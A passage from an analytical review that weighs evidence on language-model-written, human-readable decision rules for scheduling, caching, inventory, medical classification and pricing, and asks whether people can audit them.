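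Without listeners, Vulcan did worse than free search. The language was equally restrictive with and without listeners, so the added cost came from the loss of history. Free search could have written code to record past availability, but it had only 100 rounds to find both that code and a good way to use the record.

Dwivedula and colleagues suggest that Vulcan performed better because it had a smaller, better-organised set of programs to search. The listeners may also have helped as hints, because Vulcan's prompt has to describe them and so points the model towards averages and recent readings. A free search with the same listener library would separate the two explanations, but the paper doesn't include one. The comparison also appears to rest on a single search of each kind, so luck may account for part of the difference.

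When the scheduler could also move a job between regions, Vulcan's savings were about 7% smaller than free search's, although its rule still beat a version of Uniform Progress in four of six scenarios. Vulcan had to use one function to decide whether to move and another to pick the destination, so the rule couldn't base its decision to move on how attractive a particular region looked. Dwivedula and colleagues acknowledge that this drawback of the interface grows as more decisions depend on each other.

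### Vulcan against hand-written rules

For its final cache test, Vulcan wrote a separate rule for each of 32 settings, which combined eight recordings from companies such as Meta and Twitter with two cache sizes and two treatments of item size. Against nine published rules, Vulcan's rule ranked first in two settings and in the top three in 13. It came within 1% of the best published rule in six settings and within 5% in another six, so it was more than 5% behind in at least 18.

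The best of the nine is a demanding standard because it changes from setting to setting, and an operator would have to test all nine to find it. Some of the gains were large. On one Twitter recording, Vulcan's rule missed 35.4% of requests, while two well-known recent rules, SIEVE and S3-FIFO, missed 73.4% and 72.5%. But there was no free search in these settings, so nobody can tell whether the restrictions caused the shortfall in the other settings.

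The need for speed may have caused some of the performance loss. The search stopped any rule that took more than 100 seconds on the first million requests, which favours simple formulas. To save time, the template also recalculated an item's score only when the item entered the cache or someone requested it, so a rule couldn't gradually lower the score of an idle item. Even so, Vulcan's rules took 13.4 times as long to run as FIFO on average. LRB, a learned rule that beat Vulcan in six settings, took 361 times as long as FIFO. Removing the listeners in caching reduced the average improvement by only 0.84%. An item's age, size and request count already summarise much of its past, whereas the spot scheduler without listeners had only the latest reading.

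Vulcan's third task was to choose which pages (blocks of memory) a computer should keep in its fast memory. A rule developed on one test program beat ARMS, a recent hand-designed system, by 14.2% on that program and matched it on three others. Another rule, developed on a program that explores a graph, reached only 96% of ARMS's performance on that program. Dwivedula and colleagues suspect a rule that scores each page separately can't capture the program's irregular jumps through memory. But ARMS also scores pages separately, so this doesn't explain why ARMS did better.

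The restrictions also require the developer to write a template for each task. The templates were 62 to 104 lines long, and the one for caches covered all 32 settings.

### Readable rules against neural networks

A requirement for readable code excludes neural networks, which can represent much more complicated behaviour. Huang and colleagues compared readable code with neural networks on 30 supermarket products. Each method learned from a year of daily sales and then managed the stock for 30 days. Orders took five days to arrive, and a lost sale cost ten times as much as holding a unit for a day. A method succeeded on a product if it cost less than the best of the five textbook rules.

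One of the neural methods, A3C, learns by trial and error. The other, E2E, learns to turn data directly into orders.

| Products | Cases | InvEvolve | E2E | A3C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery | 12 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Produce | 13 | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Drugstore and general goods | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Meat and deli | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All | 30 | 20 | 16 | 11 |

InvEvolve's lead over E2E is too small to count as evidence that it is better. The paper doesn't report how often the methods succeeded on the same products, but even with the overlap most favourable to InvEvolve that the published counts allow, two equally good methods would differ by this much about 22% of the time. InvEvolve's lead over A3C may be statistically significant, depending on how much their successes overlapped. Two drugstore products are too few to show that neural networks suit that category.

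The methods also had different information. The language model could read a product's name and category, from which it might infer that the product spoils quickly. Huang and colleagues say that standard neural methods can't use such text as directly. The textbook rules don't account for promotions, so a machine-written rule may beat them just because it uses more data. The choice of products may also have affected the results, since it excluded any product with no sales on 20% or more of days. Huang and colleagues suggest that A3C did well on drugstore goods partly because demand for them is slower and more irregular.

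A 30-day test can also miss a fault that only becomes expensive later. The cucumber rule cost 23.5% less than the best textbook rule in this test, but it can let excess stock build up month after month.

Baek offers stronger evidence that readable code can match neural networks. In an earlier study of the lost-sales problem, A3C beat the standard ordering rules at lead times of five to ten periods. The researchers noticed that the trained network alternated between two order sizes, and a simple rule that did the same performed as well as the network. GPT-5.6 Sol's readable rule beat this alternating rule at every lead time in that range.

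The readable rule also took much less time to produce. Testing one configuration of A3C took about 24 hours of processor time, and the tuning procedure tried about 250 configurations, or roughly 6,000 hours in total. GPT-5.6 Sol took ten minutes to write one algorithm for all 19 cases with fixed lead times, and the algorithm then tuned itself to each case in about three seconds.

Baek found a similar result for production lines in which jobs return to the same station several times and each station chooses which queue to serve next. The earlier results came from PPO, another method that learns by trial and error, which used a separate network for each line. A single algorithm written by GPT-5.6 Sol had a lower cost than PPO on five of the six lines, and its cost was 5.0% lower on average.

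These neural results date from 2022, so newer networks might do better. Baek also can't rule out that the model's training data included the test problems or their solutions. The generated programs had to return a permitted action and finish quickly, and they couldn't call a language model, but they didn't have to be monotone, and nobody proved anything about their arithmetic. The study shows that code people can read need not perform worse than a network, but it doesn't measure how much formal checks would reduce performance.

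### How InvEvolve reached 83%

In its best-known result, which uses synthetic data, InvEvolve beat the best textbook rule in 25 of 30 cases (83%), compared with 13 for the same language model before training. The rules were tested on 30 days of demand that the model had not seen. Five of the ten industries in the test were also missing from the training data, and InvEvolve beat the best textbook rule in 15 of the 17 cases from those industries.

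However, Huang and colleagues appear to have used these 30 cases to choose which version of the model to report. They saved versions at several points during training and tested each on the 30 cases. The success rate stayed between 43% and 47% at first, rose to 62%, peaked at 83% and then fell to 67%. They call the 83% version the best checkpoint and use it as InvEvolve. The paper describes no separate set of cases for choosing it.

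Choosing the highest of several scores favours versions that were lucky. If three versions each had a true success rate of 75% and their scores varied independently, the highest score on 30 cases would average about 82%. Even without this problem, 25 successes in 30 are compatible with a true rate from about 66% to 93%. The fall to 67% is a difference of only five cases, so either chance or overfitting could explain it.

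As far as the paper reports, the supermarket products were not used to make this choice, so their 67% success rate is probably a better estimate of performance on new products.

The reported savings are also incomplete, because Huang and colleagues average them only over the successes. On the supermarket data, InvEvolve reduced costs by 9.2% on average in its 20 successes. An average increase of 18.4% in the other ten cases would bring the average change over all 30 to zero. On the synthetic data, it reduced costs by 15.9% on average in 25 successes, and only an average increase of almost 80% in the five failures would cancel that saving.

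None of these experiments measures how much InvEvolve's white-box constraints reduce its performance, because Huang and colleagues never ran the search without them. The comparison with the untrained model measures the effect of training, and the comparisons with textbook rules and neural networks change the whole method. A direct test would run the same model on the same products with the same budget, once with the validity check g and once without it.

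### More constants to tune

Comparing Tilted-PIC with the capped base-stock rule shows the effect of a narrow template more clearly, because both rules receive the same information and the capped rule is a special case of Tilted-PIC. Huang and colleagues also tested Tilted-CBS, from their other long search. It has the elastic cap, but its order before capping always covers the whole gap. They compared the rules in 96 simulated scenarios and counted a cost difference of more than 2% as a win or a loss.

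| Rule | Constants to tune | Wins over capped rule | Ties | Losses | Average change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted-CBS | 3 | 18 | 74 | 4 | −0.60% |
| Tilted-PIC | 4 | 41 | 47 | 8 | −1.52% |

With perfect tuning, neither rule could do worse than the capped rule, because each becomes the capped rule under some choice of constants. The losses therefore come from imperfect tuning. The tuner had 50 attempts for every rule, although the capped rule has only two constants and the others have more. The wider families contained better rules, but the tuner sometimes ended up with a worse one. Most of Tilted-PIC's losses came when lead times were short and lost sales were expensive, where the capped rule is already close to the best possible.

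The size of the reported savings is doubtful. Huang and colleagues cite Linwei Xin's earlier finding that the capped rule costs at most about 1.4% more than the best possible rule when demand follows a geometric distribution. They say their scenarios follow Xin's design, yet they report that under geometric demand Tilted-PIC costs 2.3% less than the capped rule on average, and 7.8% less in one scenario. If Xin's figures apply, no rule could beat a well-tuned capped rule by either amount.

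Poor tuning of the capped rule is one likely explanation. Another is that the tuner fitted the constants to chance patterns in the simulated demand, which is easier with four constants than with two. Each simulation covered 2,000 periods, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they scored the tuned rules on fresh demand. The 41 wins to 8 are therefore weak evidence that the capped rule's narrow form worsens performance by anything like 1.5%.

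### Which restrictions are expensive

Baek's production lines show how much the choice of template can matter. The well-known maximum-pressure rule scores each queue by multiplying its service speed by its length minus the length of the next queue on the job's route. Each station serves its highest-scoring queue. A more flexible version adds an adjustable weight and bonus for every queue.

Tuned weights and bonuses cut the cost to 57.8% of the basic rule's cost on the line with two stations and to 23.5% on the line with seven. A template without these constants would therefore have a cost 1.7 to 4.3 times as high. GPT-5.6 Sol's version had other freedoms, such as giving less weight to the next queue and never letting a station stand idle while it had work, but these changed the average cost by at most 0.25%. Limiting the model to the published flexible version would therefore have sacrificed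 almost no performance.

Baek's inventory results also allow a rough estimate of how much requiring monotonicity reduces performance. Baek tuned GPT-5.6 Sol's ordering rule with and without its uncertainty term, the part that can break monotonicity, on all 19 cases with fixed lead times. Including the term reduced the inventory cost in every case, by 0.447% on average.

Without the term, the rule orders up to a target for projected stock. More stock today never leaves less stock later, so if the projection is accurate, the order can't rise as stock rises. An operator who dropped the term to guarantee monotonicity would therefore lose about half a percent in performance, and might lose less with a different monotone rule. Rossi and colleagues found similarly small losses for shops whose customers wait.

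A task description that is too general can reduce performance far more than a restriction does. Baek asked GPT-5.6 Sol for one algorithm to control any network with up to seven servers and 21 queues, and also for a separate algorithm for each type of network. On seven small networks for which Baek could compute the optimal cost, the separate algorithms' costs were at most 0.006% above it. The general algorithm's costs were between 2.8% and 98.2% above it. The general algorithm used a reasonable all-purpose formula, but these networks need cut-offs that depend on how the queues connect.

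The results also depend on which model writes the rules. On the six lost-sales cases with a known optimum, Baek gave several models the same freedom to write one algorithm. GPT-5.1's rules cost 30% to 79% more than the optimum, GPT-5.4's cost 1.7% to 3.3% more, and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost at most 0.14% more. OpenAI released these three models within eight months. Vulcan's advantage over free search on spot machines was measured with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and a stronger model might benefit less from a restricted interface. The 7% loss across regions could then become more typical, because even a better model can't express decisions that the interface leaves out.

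## Can people audit the rules that pass?

Anyone who knows Python can read the ordering rules that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote for Baek, but they may not understand the rules or be able to correct them. A rule is readable if a person can follow its code from the state to the action, and the code itself is the evidence for this. A person understands a rule if they can predict its action in a new case and notice when the action is wrong. Showing this takes an experiment in which people make predictions and look for known mistakes. A rule is correctable if someone who finds a wrong action can replace that action in time, and the best evidence for this is records of real corrections.

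Tilted-PIC, for example, is readable, but a reader can easily miss that some settings make its cap useless.

### Medical rules in a small grammar

In *Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes rules that classify patients, for example by whether they have depression. Every rule in the method, MHL, consists of simple tests. A test compares one measurement with a fixed number ("age is at least 65") or checks whether a category is on a list. The rule can negate tests and join them with "and" and "or".

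The grammar allows two forms. A branching rule is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a class. A scoring rule gives points for each condition that holds and compares the total with a cut-off. Here is a small scoring rule that uses example conditions from the paper (the points and the cut-off are for illustration):

```python
def predict(features):
    score = 0
    if 55 < features["age"] < 65:
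        score += 1
    if features["age"] >= 65:
        score += 2
    if features["systolic_bp"] < 90:
        score += 3
    return 1 if score >= 4 else 0
```

A 60-year-old with a systolic blood pressure of 85 scores 4, so the rule returns 1, for high risk. A 70-year-old with a pressure of 120 scores 2, so the rule returns 0. The total reaches 4 exactly when the patient is over 55 and has a pressure below 90, so the extra point for being 65 or over never changes the result. A reader could follow every line and miss this, because the code seems to treat people of 65 and over as being at higher risk than people of 60.

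The software does not enforce the grammar. The prompt permits "any deterministic rule set" in plain Python, and the automatic checks cover only things like syntax, undefined names and whether the code loads. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these checks do not cover every execution path or the medical reasoning.

Before writing a rule, the model receives statistics on each measurement and a model-written table of medical knowledge. It then revises the rule in small steps, changing one or two numbers or adding or removing at most two conditions. After each revision, it receives examples of patients whom the rule misclassified, including some whom the previous version got right. The system keeps every version and picks the one that performs best on separate validation data. In one example, the initial rule recognised about 95% of positive patients but only about 15% of negative ones, and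 the system chose a more balanced version after nine revisions.

Half the patients in the main tests were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Task | Training patients | Accuracy of MHL | Logistic regression | Best of ten other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 10 | 53.3% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Depression | 3,000 | 56.1% | 63.3% | 68.8% |
| Critical care | 10 | 64.1% | 57.3% | 58.2% |
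| Critical care | 3,000 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 75.8% |

Xu and colleagues describe MHL's performance as comparable to that of the best existing methods. That is generous, since MHL was the least accurate of the 11 methods for depression with 3,000 training patients. Their more favourable rankings use F1, which weights precision and recall equally. When half the patients are positive, a rule that labels everyone positive has an F1 of 0.667. MHL's F1 for depression was below that at all six training sizes. Its lead in critical care with ten training patients is more convincing because it also led in accuracy.

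MHL also performed well when nearly all the training patients belonged to one class. On the critical-care data, with 50 patients of one class for every patient of the other, it was the only method that recognised more than 40% of each class. But its prompt told the model not to give almost everyone the same label. The other methods had no such help, and the researchers did not apply the standard corrections for unequal classes.

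The paper reports no review of the rules by clinicians. The prompt requires every branch to have a comment explaining its medical reason or intention, but the language model writes those comments too. The study therefore shows that the rules are readable, but not whether a doctor would notice a bad one.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the model could revise a rule when hospitals change what they measure. They simulated a switch between two ways of assessing sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, with only 40 new training patients. The revised rule was right 58.9% of the time, compared with 59.1% for a rule written from scratch. Revising the rule left a clear record of the changes but did not make it more accurate than starting over.

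### Prices that staff can override

A pricing system at a city-owned tourism company provides better evidence on correction. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system handles more than 1,000 pricing policies and orders that mostly arrive as screenshots of chat messages.

A language model turns each policy document into a tree of conditions in ordinary language, with one price at the end of every path. When an order comes in, the model extracts the dates, the group size and the services requested. Fixed code works out which bundles could cover those services and drops any policy that does not apply to the date or the customer. The model then chooses a path through a tree, and a fixed engine calculates the total.

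Suppose a cable car's policy is to charge 80 per person for groups of at least 20 and 100 per person for smaller groups. For a group of 30, the engine returns 2,400 if the model chooses the correct path. If the model chooses the path for smaller groups, the engine still multiplies correctly but returns the wrong price, 3,000.

Before a tree goes into use, it has to pass six validators:

| Validator | Requirement |
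|---|---|
| Completeness | The tree is well formed and has every required field |
| Units | Neighbouring prices use compatible units, such as per person or per group |
| Numbers | No price is negative or implausible |
| Conflicts | Rules for the same dates and customers do not contradict each other |
| Names | Every service exists in the company's catalogue |
| Restrictions | Conditions on use follow a fixed and/or format |

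A tree that fails any validator goes to staff for correction. As described, none of the validators compares the tree with the original document, so if the model copied a price of 80 as 90, a manager would have to notice the error. Managers can inspect and edit each tree before they publish it. However, the paper reports that adding a policy now takes about one minute instead of 20, and one minute seems too short to compare a tree carefully with a long document.

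Staff can override the system at three levels:

- Level 1: choose a different path in the same tree.
- Level 2: switch to a different policy tree.
- Level 3: correct the list of services or choose a different bundle.

The company's records show how often staff used levels 2 and 3. In 3,842 screenshot orders from the second half of 2025, they edited the list of services in 47.9% and changed the bundle in another 2.8%. They switched the policy tree in 5.7% of the remaining 1,892 orders. Zhang and colleagues attribute the frequent edits to coordinators who leave services out or change them later, not to mistakes by the system.

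To measure the choice of path, the researchers checked 2,598 prices in orders that had needed none of these corrections and whose dates and group sizes matched the company's records. Of these prices, 85.2% matched the records. The paper reports no "fatal numeric errors", but that term covers only invalid units, totals that do not add up and prices that no verified path supports. The other 384 prices came from valid paths, so they do not count as fatal. Some of them may not be mistakes, because a discount can depend on evidence, such as a military ID, that the order does not mention.

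These figures show that staff can correct the system and often do, but not what share of its mistakes they catch. If an employee accepts a wrong price, the price presumably goes into the records and later counts as correct.

### What people notice in a transparent model

To measure how many of a model's mistakes people catch, researchers have to show them cases where the model is known to be wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports a series of experiments of this kind, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features of the apartment. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented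 the model.

People who saw the two-feature formula best predicted the model's output. They were no more likely to follow that output than people who saw a black-box version of the eight-feature model, although the model's predictions were on average more accurate than their own.

The hardest test was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this prediction less than people who could not. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices closer to the US average.

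Two further experiments suggest a reason. In one, people estimated all the prices themselves before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula then corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people had so much to take in from the formula that they overlooked the strange combination of rooms.

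The participants were members of the public pricing apartments online, not auditors approving a program. An auditor has more time and can run the rule on any case. Still, the results suggest that it is useful for an auditor to write down a sensible order before running an ordering rule on an unusual state, such as an empty shelf with 80 cans on the way, and then compare the two orders.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The explanations they studied covered single recommendations, so the result may not apply to people who inspect a whole program.

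### A model as the reviewer

Winninger (2026), in *Steerability via constraints*, tested code review directly, but the reviewer was a small language model, Google's Gemma 4 e4b, not a person. The model had to find 11 planted faults in about 500 lines of Python. The code came in two versions that did the same job. The constrained version had stricter automatic checks, more exact data types and data structures that could not change after creation. It also stated the conditions the code had to satisfy, each next to the functions it concerned. In half the set-ups, the reviewer had a tool that displayed the documentation for any part of the code.

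| Code | Documentation tool | Faults found | Warnings that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | No | 6 of 11 (54.5%) | 100% |
| Unconstrained | Yes | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 100% |
| Constrained | No | 9 of 11 (81.8%) | 88.9% |
| Constrained | Yes | 10 of 11 (90.9%) | 95.7% |

The constraints and the tool each helped, although the constraints also led to some false alarms. But the best set-up found only four more faults than the worst. Even if it found everything the worst one did, a difference of four in either direction would arise by chance about one time in eight. Three of the four additional faults broke conditions that apply across the whole codebase. The reviewer may have found them because those conditions were next to the functions, not because the code was stricter.

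Winninger calls the experiment preliminary and reports that an earlier version gave the opposite result. In that version, which used a different prompt and eight faults, the reviewer found five faults in the unconstrained code and four in the constrained code with the tool. How a reviewer works through the code may therefore matter as much as the constraints.

### What can defeat an audit

A rule can pass every check described so far and still be hard to audit, most obviously because it is too long. Of the two forms in MHL's grammar, scoring rules become harder to audit with length than branching rules do. A branching rule with 20 end points has 20 paths to read, whereas a scoring rule with 20 independent conditions has more than a million combinations. Xu and colleagues accept that large rules may become hard to read and maintain. The remedy is to limit size. With a limit of six conditions,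 for example, a scoring rule would have at most 64 combinations, which fit on a page. The limit should count parts of the syntax tree rather than lines, because a model can fit a lot of logic into one line.

Dead code is code that never affects the result, like a branch in the best steel-rolling rule. Suppose Tilted-PIC, with its target of 60, contained this line:

`if position < 20 and gap < 30: return 0`

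The condition that seems to let a nearly empty shop order nothing is never true, because the gap is above 40 whenever the position is below 20. An SMT solver can prove this, and a program can then delete the line and confirm that every order stays the same. However, if the solver's constraints rule out negative stock, it will also report a branch that handles negative stock as dead code, and deleting that branch may remove the shop's protection against a typing error.

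Names and comments can mislead because they do not affect what the code does. A variable called `safety_limit` might limit nothing, and a comment might give a sound medical reason for a threshold that the code applies in the wrong direction. A script can remove the comments and give every variable except the inputs a neutral name. The reviewer then writes down what the rule does before reading the language model's explanation. This is like estimating an apartment's price before seeing the pricing model.

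A permitted input can also stand in for a forbidden one. Suppose a lender forbids rules from using ethnicity, but a rule refuses everyone who lives outside the north of a city. Suppose also that 80% of one ethnic group and 20% of another live in the north. The rule then refuses 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. An access check passes the rule because the rule never reads ethnicity. MHL ranks measurements by how strongly they are associated with the outcome, so such a stand-in could easily rank near the top.

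An auditor can test the effect of each input, such as the address, by changing only that input in each application and counting how many decisions change. This shows how much the rule relies on the address, but not whether the address is a proxy for ethnicity. To find that out, the auditor also has to compare refusal rates between ethnic groups, which requires data on ethnicity that the rule must not read. The comparison also helps when several inputs each reveal a little about ethnicity and together reveal a lot.

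Finally, there may be too many candidate rules for anyone to read. If a supermarket had a separate rule for each of 30,000 products, reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, or nearly three working years. Automatic screening can discard rules that fail a check and group those that differ only in their constants, so that a person reads each formula once. People then need to read only the rules that the operator might install. Those rules need close reading, because if the search has found a gap in the screening, the rules that exploit it are likely to rank highest.

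### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires more than readable code for high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover accuracy and limitations. People overseeing a system must be able to understand its limitations, stay aware of the tendency to trust its output automatically, and override or stop it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment moved the start of the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and the later one to AI in certain regulated products, which can include medical devices. A rule for ordering soft drinks is unlikely to count as high-risk. The Act's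 preamble also excludes systems based on rules defined only by people, but it is unclear how this applies to a fixed program that a language model wrote and a person approved.
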